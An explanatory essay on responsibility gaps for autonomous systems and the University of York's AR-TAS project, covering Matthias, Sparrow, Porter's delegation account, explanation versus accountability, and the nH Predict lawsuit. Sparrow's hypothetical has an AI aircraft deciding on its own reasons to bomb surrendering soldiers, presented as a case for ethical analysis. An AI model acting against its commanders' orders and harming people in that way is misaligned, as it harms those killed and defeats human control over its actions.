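# Responsibility gaps and accountability for AI in the work of York's AR-TAS project

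## The responsibility gap and the York project that took it up

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being morally responsible for it. Andreas Matthias named the problem in his paper *The responsibility gap* (2004). He imagines a version of the robot dog Sony began selling in 1999 that can adjust its own gait. It learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power, and one day, while galloping through a flat, it hits a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. The real robot could already learn new movements. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have disagreed since the paper appeared about whether anyone is to blame in such cases. One group at the University of York in England took up the question and formed a project called Assuring Responsibility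 for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS). An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions or acts in the world without direct, real-time human control.

The two usual conditions for responsibility are control and knowledge. Control requires that the person acted voluntarily and could have done otherwise, or that the act followed from their own reasons. Knowledge requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what would follow. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018), a York paper that came before the project, traces both conditions to Aristotle. He held that people deserve praise or blame only for voluntary acts, which originate in the agent and are done knowingly. Compulsion is therefore an excuse, and ignorance can be too, but someone who took too little care to find out what an act would do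 can deserve blame for that. An engineer who does not know what a product will do may therefore have an excuse or may have been careless, depending on what the engineer could have found out.

### Machines that learn, and a weapon that chooses

Matthias begins with a demanding version of the control condition, under which a responsible agent must know the particular facts surrounding the act and be able to choose freely among alternatives. His next premise is that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

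Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement, and he supports the claim with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the system keeps learning by trial and error while it is in use, so errors are part of its design. Matthias imagines a lift that learns this way and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

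Matthias also argues that human supervision cannot restore control where the machine works too fast, has more information than its operator, or replaces an absent expert, as with automated lung-cancer diagnosis in a remote district. He adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that blaming someone regardless would be unjust.

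Matthias accepts that harm without a culprit is not new. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. The argument therefore depends on the class of such cases growing, which is easier to grant now than in 2004. The weaker step is from "nobody could predict this event" to "nobody is responsible for it". The lift's maker could not foresee this executive's wait but surely knew that some passengers would wait too long. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistic about how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against error, and so does not settle who is responsible. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. It may not be so different, because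 if a maker can be at fault for releasing a machine with known risks, someone may be to blame for the harm even though no one foresaw the particular accident.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

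The programmers are the first candidates for responsibility, and if they were negligent, they are responsible. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, in which case those who send it out take on the risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the argument that a system that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices, he argues, would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

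Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as with long-range artillery, where whoever gives the order accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. If the weapon does choose, the officer's orders influence its actions but do not determine them, and a court that convicted the officer would be punishing them for a decision they did not control.

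The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, being morally responsible means being a fit object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. To be punished, a machine would have to be able to suffer, and in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it proved innocent. No existing or planned weapon is close to having this capacity. A weapon that had it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it.

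Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for the adults who send them out to control, yet too immature to be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow's last premise is that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, because the enemy's lives are worth at least that much and grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed and why. Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

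Sparrow and Matthias are often cited together, but they disagree about what breaks the link between people and harm. Matthias says it is unpredictability. Sparrow points out that artillery is unpredictable too, yet officers answer for it, and he argues that the link breaks because the machine itself decides. His argument therefore depends on how much autonomy a weapon has, and he grants that the weapons of 2007 were still much like other long-range arms. It also depends on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Porter attacked that principle in a 2021 doctoral thesis that predates AR-TAS. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible and propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to answer for whatever the robots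 do. This would give a court a defendant, but one without control over the robots, so whether that person would deserve the blame remains open.

### Four gaps and many hands

Both arguments concern blame, which is only part of what people want when a machine has harmed them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. A culpability gap opens when nobody deserves blame for a harm, as after a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell the patient the grounds for the diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot fulfil their duty to explain themselves to a public forum, for example because the contractor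 that sold them decision software cannot or will not say why it failed. An active responsibility gap exists when engineers, managers or users do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

The same paper argues that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Large organisations had long produced it through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed to an outcome. An automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, a firm that supplied the digital systems, perhaps another that supplied the machine learning, other drivers whose journeys provided data, and public bodies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each may have a legitimate excuse. Machine learning makes the problem worse because its opacity means that even a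 diligent participant may be unable to foresee what the whole system will do.

If the gap is old, perhaps it is tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse with no one to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while for a learning system that is still in dispute. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but if what is missing is a standard of care, people can work on supplying one, and safety engineers are well placed to help.

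York's early papers deal with the culpability gap. AR-TAS later also covered part of the active responsibility gap, since it set out to assign duties to people before anything goes wrong, and York's work on explanation is relevant to the moral accountability gap. The public accountability gap is the least prominent of the four. The project's stated aims mention regulators and healthcare organisations but do not treat public bodies as a separate problem. The term "moral accountability" can mislead, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it for a duty to explain oneself, whereas the York group uses it for deserving blame.

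### How the York group entered the debate

Zoe Porter, a philosopher, and Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer, both at York, wrote the 2018 paper with Helen Monkhouse of the vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and John Bragg of the missile maker MBDA, for a workshop on safety engineering. They argue that handing any task to someone else opens a small gap, because the other party may act against one's wishes. Handing it to an autonomous system widens the gap through a loss of control over what the system does, which is the causal part, and a loss of understanding of how it does it, which is the epistemic part. With a self-driving car, developing the ability to overtake belongs to the causal part, and understanding how the car will use that ability belongs to the epistemic part.

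Porter and colleagues then compare this with ordinary safety practice. Engineers define a system's boundary, list the hazards, add safety functions and test the result. For cars and aircraft, a regulator approves the first vehicle of a type on the assumption that the thousandth will behave like it. Learning undermines that assumption. Two cars of the same design will behave differently once each has learned from its own journeys, and when one of them errs, engineers may be unable to tell a fault in the design from a fault in what the car has learned. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts of the gap overlap, since a system designed to learn can change what it is able to do. They diagnose the problem more than they solve it, and they end with questions for engineers. But they trace the loss of control to particular steps of a process that people can alter, whereas Matthias had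 treated it as an unavoidable consequence of the technology.

Burton, Habli and colleagues, including a lawyer and a doctor, wrote a second paper before the project began. *Mind the Gaps*, published online in 2019 and in a 2020 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three gaps, all caused by an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves moral blame for what the system decided. In a liability gap, the victim bears the loss because the law gives them no one to claim compensation from.

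One of the paper's two case studies, AI Clinician, shows how the semantic gap can produce a responsibility gap. The program advises intensive-care staff on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 recorded measurements. Its designers want it to treat patients well, but they can specify this only in terms of data in the electronic record, which misses some fluid losses. The program might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom any doctor at the bedside could see already had too much. Such advice does not reflect what the designers intended, which weakens the control condition, and they could hardly foresee every such case, which weakens the knowledge condition. A doctor still makes the final decision, so the responsibility gap is narrower than with a driverless car,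 though busy staff may come to rely on the program too much.

The argument for the liability gap relies mainly on English law. Under vicarious liability, an employer must normally pay for the negligence of its staff, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A machine is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so a hospital that replaces a doctor's judgement with a program may remove the claim the patient would have had. If it was reasonable for the doctor to follow the program, the doctor was not negligent either, even where a human colleague would have been negligent to give the same advice. The patient can sue the manufacturer, but must show that the product was defective when it left the factory or that the maker should have foreseen the danger, and the semantic gap makes both hard to prove. The liability gap therefore results more from the semantic gap than from the absence of moral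 blame, and Burton and colleagues themselves insist that moral and legal responsibility do not always coincide.

Because the gaps differ, the paper proposes a different remedy for each. For the responsibility gap, it recommends that teams of designers and other experts work through borderline situations in advance, adjusting their judgements and principles until the two agree, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. For the liability gap, it proposes a statute that would treat the machine as a person only to make its user pay. The paper acknowledges that the first remedy covers only harm that stems from the design. The second would compensate victims without showing that anyone deserved blame.

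### AR-TAS

The University of York announced AR-TAS on 24 November 2021 in *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021). The national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) awarded the project £700,000 over 30 months through its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. That was the largest sum available under the funding call by UKRI (2021), which fixed the start at 1 January 2022 and so implies an end in mid-2024. One of the call's examples of what research might cover named role, moral, causal and liability responsibility, so the idea of sorting responsibility into several senses predated the project, though applicants did not have to use it. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, the call led to three grants: AR-TAS, an Oxford-led project on systems that change over long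 periods of use, and an Edinburgh-led project on making systems answerable.

Habli led the project. According to the University of York's *Project team* page, the other investigators included the software engineer John McDermid, the lawyer Phillip Morgan, and the philosophers Paul Noordhof, who works on causation, and Annette Zimmermann, who works on the politics of AI. Porter, by then in the computer science department, and Philippa Ryan, a safety engineer with long experience in industry, were co-investigators. Habli, McDermid, Morgan and Porter had co-written *Mind the Gaps*. Müller, who had argued that society can live with some gaps, sat on the advisory panel.

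The plan had three levels. Philosophers and lawyers would first clarify the concepts, engineers would then adapt methods from safety assurance, and the last level would produce a procedure for practitioners, with a "responsibility assurance case" as its main output. The team was still trying to agree on definitions across its disciplines in May 2023, more than halfway through the grant, when Sean Riley interviewed Habli in the podcast episode *AI & Taking Responsibility*.

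The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines two terms that recur in the project's documents, tracing responsibility and allocating it. Tracing means working back from what a system decided or caused, "as far as this is possible", to the choices of the people who designed, built, operated or used it, in order to understand how the outcome came about. Allocating means assigning people roles across the system's life and settling beforehand who would bear legal liability, and who would bear moral responsibility, for each kind of outcome. Habli said at the launch that the work was about trust and transparency, not blame. That describes tracing well enough, since investigators can follow a chain of decisions without condemning anyone. Allocating moral responsibility is harder to separate from blame, and it presupposes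 that someone can fairly bear that responsibility, which Matthias and Sparrow deny.

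## Porter's argument that delegating to a machine keeps humans responsible

Matthias and Sparrow conclude that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that machines do. In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts part of their reasoning but rejects the conclusion. Porter also departs from the York papers of 2018 and 2020, which treated this responsibility gap as real. Porter submitted the thesis in June 2021, five months before York announced AR-TAS.

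The thesis concerns harm that nobody foresaw and that nobody was careless in failing to foresee, because the case for a responsibility gap is strongest there. Sometimes the machine behaves as people expect and only the harm is a surprise. In one of Porter's examples, a missile destroys a terrorist munitions factory as planned, but debris then contaminates the only clean water for a village below. In other cases, people do not expect the machine's behaviour.

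Porter uses an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to assess how much control people lose. On this account, a person controls an outcome if they can prevent it, or if they bring it about through a process that responds to their own reasons. People always keep some of this control over an autonomous system, because people decided to build it and to use it. But a learning system may respond to features of its data that no person would count as a reason, and a user who gets a few seconds' warning may be unable to step in. Control therefore sometimes fails, and foresight fails by definition in the cases under study, but Porter denies that a responsibility gap follows.

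Porter makes two objections to Sparrow's argument. The first is that the imagined aircraft has too rich a mind, since a machine that killed deliberately and for reasons would seem to be as responsible as a human soldier. The second is that Sparrow grants that a commander who sends the weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong, but denies that the commander is accountable when it does. Porter largely agrees with critics who reply that a commander who cannot control the harm can still control the risk of harm, and that others may fairly judge the commander for taking that risk. The second objection is more serious because, as Porter also points out, the gap argument does not depend on the machine having a mind.

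### The decision to delegate

Philosophers recognise an exception to the control and knowledge conditions. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control or awareness at that moment, but the driver chose to drink and then to drive, and responsibility traces back to those choices. Porter argues that the people behind an autonomous system are in a similar position, since they bring about the loss of control and go ahead despite it. With an autonomous system, however, a machine acts between the choice and the harm, so Porter also needs a principle that makes people responsible for harm caused through a proxy.

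Porter bases human responsibility on delegation, building on work by the philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. A washing machine replaces a launderer, but its makers and user settle in advance what it will do. The makers of a learning system leave part of its behaviour to depend on what it has learned. Porter argues that this is enough to make using the system an act of delegation, even if it has no mind. Müller had objected that such machines merely extend automation. Porter replies that instructions leaving behaviour open differ in kind from instructions that fix it.

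Developers, regulators and users are the principals, and each group makes the decision to delegate at a different level. Developers "bind" the system by setting its goals, choosing its data and testing it. Regulators approve it for a particular use and decide how much risk is acceptable. Users then hand the task to the machine, which does their job in a way that reflects the developers' decisions within the regulators' limits.

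Delegation also has three features that, Porter argues, place responsibility on the principals:

- **Instigation:** the principal sets the task going.
- **Substitution:** the proxy takes the principal's place in carrying it out.
- **Authorisation:** the principal approves the proxy, which then acts in the principal's name, an idea that goes back to Thomas Hobbes.

Instigation alone does not make someone responsible for an outcome. For example, someone who starts a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But Porter concludes that when all three features are present, the outcome is as attributable to the principals as if they had acted personally, even if no one foresaw it. Others may then fairly ask them to justify their part in the decision and judge them on the answer, though this does not settle whether they deserve blame.

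### The test for blame

Blame depends on how the principals treated the people they put at risk. On Porter's test, a principal escapes blame only by meeting three conditions:

1. The principal was not negligent, meaning that they did not fall below a reasonable standard of care.
2. In assessing the risk, the principal weighed moral values such as fairness as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. They might ask whether the people at risk also benefit, and whether those people can refuse.
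3. The purpose of delegating was good enough to justify the risk.

A morally neutral purpose, such as convenience, fails the third condition. Porter calls the test a rule of thumb and defends its strictness by the kind of risk involved. Being hurt by a machine may be especially distressing, nobody may be able to stop the machine in time, and a human doing the same job might never have caused the harm.

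In an example Porter works through in detail, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her fully self-driving car. To avoid a traffic jam, the car takes a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows on the road. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars. The sensors miss the child at first because of the shadows, and when the car prompts Jacinta to take over, she has too little time to do so. The car hits and injures the child.

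The injury is attributable to Jacinta, to the regulators who approved the car and to the engineers who bound it. Whether they are to blame depends on details that Porter partly leaves open. Jacinta was using the car where it had approval, and people find it hard to watch a machine for long, so she may not have been negligent. She is partly to blame if this was a vanity trip in a new toy, but may not be if she chose the car because it pollutes less or is safer. The regulators would be to blame if they had approved such cars to show off Britain's technology. The engineers face the hardest questions, because dappled sunlight is common and their hazard analysis should have caught it. They could escape blame if the light was unusual in a way that careful testing had missed, but only if they had also weighed the moral side of the risk and had a better aim than selling as many cheap cars as possible.

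A second case is set in a care home in north-east England. Its manager, David, has introduced robots that help residents stand up, which spares the staff heavy lifting. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and each robot adapts its pressure and speed to the user. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

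Porter gives no verdict on blame here, but applying the same test suggests one. The injury is attributable to David because he adopted the robots, even if someone else started the lift, and also to the developers and whoever approved the design. David probably escapes blame, because he had good grounds to trust the robots, the residents who bear the risk also benefit, and sparing staff from exhausting work is a serious purpose, though it would matter whether Tom could have asked for a human carer instead. The developers are harder to excuse, because if engineers should expect dappled sunlight on a road, they should arguably also expect a lawnmower outside a care home.

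### Authorising what nobody foresaw

David authorised a robot to help Tom up safely, and it is hard to see how that makes him responsible for an injury he could not have predicted. Porter replies that giving up control of the details is part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls how the assistant does it, and someone who delegates on those terms takes on the moral consequences. An employer's vicarious liability for its staff is similar, and Porter suggests that the delegation argument could help justify a version of it for machines.

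This reply shows that David accepted a risk of surprises, but it does not quite show that the injury is his as if he had acted personally. Suppose David had lifted Tom himself and hurt him because of a weakness in the shoulder that no doctor had found. David could still plead ignorance, so treating the robot's act as his own cannot remove that excuse. The earlier decision might remove it, as it does for the drunk driver, but the driver could foresee that driving drunk might injure someone. The principals of an autonomous system have a similar but more general foresight, since they know that it may cause harm in ways they cannot list. Much of the responsibility that Porter attributes to authorisation seems to come from that general foresight.

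A simpler account would treat the machine as a tool and hold its makers and users responsible. Users set tools to work and makers vouch for them, so this account has something like instigation and authorisation. According to Porter, it lacks substitution. Without substitution, having to answer for harm they blamelessly failed to foresee would be a burden that comes with people's roles, whether or not they deserve it.

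But substitution fits some of the principals badly. Porter concedes in a footnote that the lifting robot takes the place of another person, not the principal. It doesn't take its developers' place either. Porter says that it represents their decisions, and that regulators meet the condition only indirectly. Substitution is therefore clearest for someone like Jacinta, whose car does her driving, and weakest for the people with the most influence over how the machine behaves. A defender of the tool account could argue, without relying on substitution, that developers are responsible because they released a product they knew they could not fully predict.

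### Strictness and the number of principals

Driving an ordinary car to the supermarket also puts pedestrians at some risk. If convenience is too weak a purpose to justify such a risk, a careful driver who hits a child through bad luck would seem to deserve blame too. Porter restricts the test to autonomous systems because of the special risks they bring, and adds that a fault in one machine may recur in every machine of its type, so even an unlikely harm threatens many people.

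Those are good reasons to be strict with manufacturers and regulators, but they are weaker when the principal is Jacinta. If her car drives more safely than she does, she endangers pedestrians less than a neighbour who drives to the same shop, yet only she needs a moral justification. The test also depends heavily on motive. Two owners could make the same trip in the same car, one for safety and the other for fun, and only the second would be to blame for an identical accident. Luck matters as well, since most people who ride for fun will hit nobody. On this point Porter follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that the unlucky person is no more blameworthy than the others but is blameworthy for more things.

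Porter's best defence of strictness is that a laxer standard would encourage "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, sees the same danger in armed forces, whose commanders may treat such systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. This danger is a strong reason to make principals answer for their decisions, but a weaker reason to blame those who answer honestly and turn out to have had an ordinary motive. A strict test may not stop the dishonest either, because a company can always claim a noble purpose. Porter rightly replies that persuading people of a good purpose is different from having one, but this does not help an investigator tell the two apart.

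The test may also apply to too many people. The injured child's parent might learn that members of three or more groups are all responsible, and Porter admits this would be little comfort. The thesis therefore limits principals to those who make the final decision at each level. They could have a duty to name themselves and document their reasons, and some would bear more responsibility than others. These changes make the principals easier to find, but can leave out the person who made the mistake, such as a worker whose error damaged a computer chip long before anyone approved the finished machine. Porter offers no method for dividing responsibility beyond judging each case on its details. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is this abundance of responsibility, and that calling it a gap misdescribes it.

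### Whether a machine could share responsibility

Porter holds that only humans are responsible for what today's machines do, but thinks this could change. Human proxies share responsibility with their principals when they knowingly and freely carry out an immoral instruction, or when they deliberately go beyond what the principal asked. A machine could share responsibility too if it were able to act for moral reasons. Causing harm is not enough, since a mosquito that spreads malaria causes harm but is not a moral agent.

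Porter imagines that Jacinta's car detects a person lying on the pavement next to a pushchair and three small children. The car leaves its planned route, stops and calls an ambulance, although this sets back the goal its engineers gave it. The engineers had not trained it to help, and it learned to do so from its surroundings. Porter thinks this would count, at least minimally, as acting for moral reasons, and that a machine that regularly did such things could bear a small share of responsibility, while its principals would keep theirs.

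Porter argues that the car's help could be moral even if the car has merely learned that helping serves its goal in the long run, because people often benefit from helping others too, and their help can still be moral. Responsibility also requires some understanding of what one is doing. Porter argues that information has meaning for a machine that uses it to adapt, and that people might come to feel gratitude or resentment towards such cars. These feelings are weak evidence of understanding, because people could have them towards a machine that understood nothing.

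### Rival answers

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, challenges the gap argument at an earlier step and denies that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. In relevantly similar situations, the harm would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. Porter agrees that this is a kind of control but thinks that responsibility needs a deeper explanation than having set the machine going. Himmelreich's answer is simpler and fits the commander well, but it does not address the knowledge condition, so it does not settle whether anyone is responsible for the unforeseen harms central to the thesis.

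*Reasons-Responsive Machine Compatibilism* (2022), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Manchester, also holds people responsible, but for a different reason. It treats current systems as potential moral agents that respond to reasons but are being manipulated, and concludes that users are responsible for what the systems do. Porter's account seems fairer to users, who often know far less about a machine than the people who designed and approved it.

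The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Porter reaches a similar conclusion but has to identify particular people, which makes the argument easier to attack and more useful to an investigator. Peter Königs doubts that gaps matter, arguing that those who worry about them have not made clear when they occur or why they would be bad. On why gaps would be bad, Porter answers that identifying the right people is a matter of justice, because someone hurt by a machine will naturally ask who did this and who is to blame.

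On another view, there may be gaps, but the harder problem is a trade-off. If self-driving cars killed fewer people than human drivers but left victims with weaker claims to redress, society would have to weigh the lives saved against the justice it owed those victims. The third condition of Porter's test involves some of this weighing, since fewer deaths can justify a risk. But the test is only for deciding whether the principals deserve blame, not how much accountability a society should give up for safer roads.

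Porter holds that cases without blame leave no responsibility gap, because the harm is still attributable to someone. That would satisfy someone who fears that nobody will have to answer for the harm, but not someone worried about what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. The strict test makes such cases rarer, but Tom's injury may be one. David could explain why he introduced the robots, and Tom could accept his explanation and still have nobody to blame. The commander in Sparrow's argument could explain to the grieving relatives why the army sent the aircraft, but perhaps not why the aircraft bombed men who were surrendering.

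## Giving an explanation and being held responsible

David, the care-home manager, can owe Tom an explanation without deserving blame, so explaining a harm and facing consequences for it are different. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argued that anyone calling for accountability should distinguish between the two. They did so in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, a three-page comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2022, nine months into AR-TAS. Five of the six authors were AR-TAS investigators, and the sixth, Tom Lawton, headed clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford.

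The comment starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the people with a right to question the actor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Porter and colleagues treat explanation and consequences as the two core features. They don't list judging as a separate feature, though it seems to belong with the consequences, which they describe as the forum's responses to the actor.

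Researchers in AI ethics often put explanation first. They work on dataset audits, incident databases, recorders that log what a robot does, and explainable AI (XAI), which comprises techniques for showing what influenced a model's output. The second feature is harder to describe in terms every discipline accepts. Some philosophers and scholars of public accountability speak of possible sanctions, but to lawyers that word suggests punishment and coercion. Porter and colleagues therefore speak of being held responsible, which means that other people actively respond to what the actor did. A moral response might be blame, a demand for an apology, or praise. A legal response might be punishment or an order to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues call exposure to these legal responses liability.

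### Why an explanation is not enough

An explanation is often needed to decide whom to hold responsible, but Porter and colleagues give three reasons why it is not enough. One is that more people owe explanations than will face consequences. After an accident, for example, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though the employer owed the duty to the victim and so has to pay.

This makes the first feature very broad. Kiener distinguishes someone who must answer for a harm from an eyewitness, who gives only a detached report of what happened. The employee in court might be only an eyewitness, so some people who owe explanations in York's sense have nothing to justify.

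Another reason is that machines do not explain anything. When people call a machine accountable because it can explain itself, Porter and colleagues take this as shorthand for saying that certain techniques help people explain what the machine did. Someone still has to work out which people owe the explanation and which should face the consequences.

The last reason is that there are different kinds of explanation. Suppose a program recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. "The program recommended insulin" is a description. "The insulin lowered the patient's glucose" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation gives reasons why the decision was right, for example that simpler treatments had failed to control the disease and insulin was likely to keep the patient alive. Porter and colleagues hold that accountability particularly needs normative explanations.

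Explainable AI (XAI) techniques can show that the patient's weight or age counted heavily towards the recommendation, or that a different input would have led to a different output, but they cannot show that age ought to count. A correlation between age and the desired outputs in the training data does not settle this either, because someone decided which outputs were desirable. The people who developed the model or chose to use it have to provide the justification. Porter and colleagues warn that those people may hide behind XAI data to avoid doing so.

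### Whose reasons count

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) are harsher about the most widely used XAI techniques and doubt that they reveal even the cause of an output. When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, a technique called LIME builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer for that applicant. It then reports what mattered in the simple model, perhaps that a higher income would have secured the loan. Another applicant would get a different simple model, because each one approximates the bank's model only for similar cases. A related technique, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Babic and colleagues regard the results as after-the-fact rationalisations, whereas the York comment allows that XAI can approximate a model's causal logic.

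Babic and colleagues argue that people have a stronger claim to a justification than to an explanation. A patient who asks why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney needs to hear how the hospital weighed need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected survival, and that race played no part. They point out that patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Their justification is close to York's normative explanation, so they agree with York about what is missing and differ mostly in vocabulary.

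But Babic and colleagues also separate the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make the act right. They observe that an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask what moved the judge. That is a sensible way to test a decision but not to decide whether someone deserves blame. A firm might release a product to beat a rival and later think of an excellent safety argument for it. The argument might justify the release without clearing the firm of blame. York's "normative explanation" covers both kinds of reason. The comment first defines it as the reasons why a decision was right and then, when discussing blame, as the reasons the actor believed favoured it. Only the second definition fits blame, and it brings back the difficulty in Porter's thesis of telling a good purpose from one that is only claimed.

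It also matters whether anyone had reasons for the decision, since a clerk who merely approves a machine's outputs may have none to give. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends avoiding uses of AI that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check the results. It argues that in other roles people can still explain their decisions, even when an opaque system supports them. York's position relies on developers and users to supply the reasons, so it needs something like this recommendation.

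Some outputs also have causes outside both the model and its makers' intentions. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) calls for "socio-structural" explanations, which show how the society around a model helped shape its outputs, and applies the idea to a racially biased algorithm for allocating healthcare. York's scheme could count such an explanation as causal, but an investigator who looked only at the model would miss it.

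### Blame and compensation

The kind of explanation needed depends on what the forum wants to do with it. Porter and colleagues argue that people deciding on moral blame must establish that the actor had some causal connection to the outcome, but should mainly examine the actor's reasons. In their example, engineers fit a car with automatic emergency braking, which injures someone in a rare case. Blaming the engineers would be unfair if they did the work diligently and for good reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject. This standard gives investigators a question to put to the people at risk, which makes it easier to apply than the standard in Porter's thesis, which required the purpose to be good enough to justify the risk.

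Strict liability does not require the defendant to give reasons. The law sometimes makes a defendant pay regardless of fault, as when an employer is vicariously liable for its staff. The court needs to know only that the defendant stood in the right relation to the harm. Such rules are justified partly on the practical ground that they ensure victims receive compensation. Porter and colleagues add that most legal cases call only for bare descriptions. That seems too strong, because a negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and defendants usually answer it by giving reasons.

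*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes who is to blame from who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer entails the other. This would divide York's second feature differently. Porter and colleagues divide it into moral and legal responses, and making amends appears in both, as a moral demand and as a court order. The conference paper's division is more useful to a victim. A rule that makes the manufacturer pay for every injury could work even if nobody understood the model, while blame would still require an inquiry into what the manufacturer knew and why it went ahead.

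People can face consequences other than moral blame or legal liability. A company might discipline an engineer for skipping a required test, whether or not anyone blames the engineer or sues. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* reserves "accountability" for systems like this, in which an institution uses rules to reward or punish behaviour, and "responsibility" for everyday praise and blame. It argues that organisations often have good moral reasons to set up such systems, because they bring benefits that ordinary blame cannot. York divides responses into moral and legal ones, which leaves no obvious place for these systems.

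### Transparency as a shield

Porter and colleagues warn that confusing the two features can help people escape consequences. A company might publish a great deal about its system without ever exposing itself to anyone's response. Work on explanation can also distract from the question of how to hold people responsible for harm involving AI. Nobody has settled that question, and injured people will not get what they want until someone does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, whose work the comment cites, write in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that where lines of accountability are blurred, people come to see harms as unfortunate accidents, and the victims bear the consequences of the "bad luck".

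Companies may also withhold the explanation. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), the families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth kept using it despite knowing of a 90% error rate, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a clinical guide and never decided coverage. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the company fought for years to limit what it disclosed, until in March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over internal documents.

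The documents include policies, training materials, staff performance records and records of how the company's AI review board worked. They should provide better evidence than any XAI technique could of whether nH Predict was only a guide, because that depends on what managers told staff to do with its output. Even with a full account, the court would still have to rule on liability.

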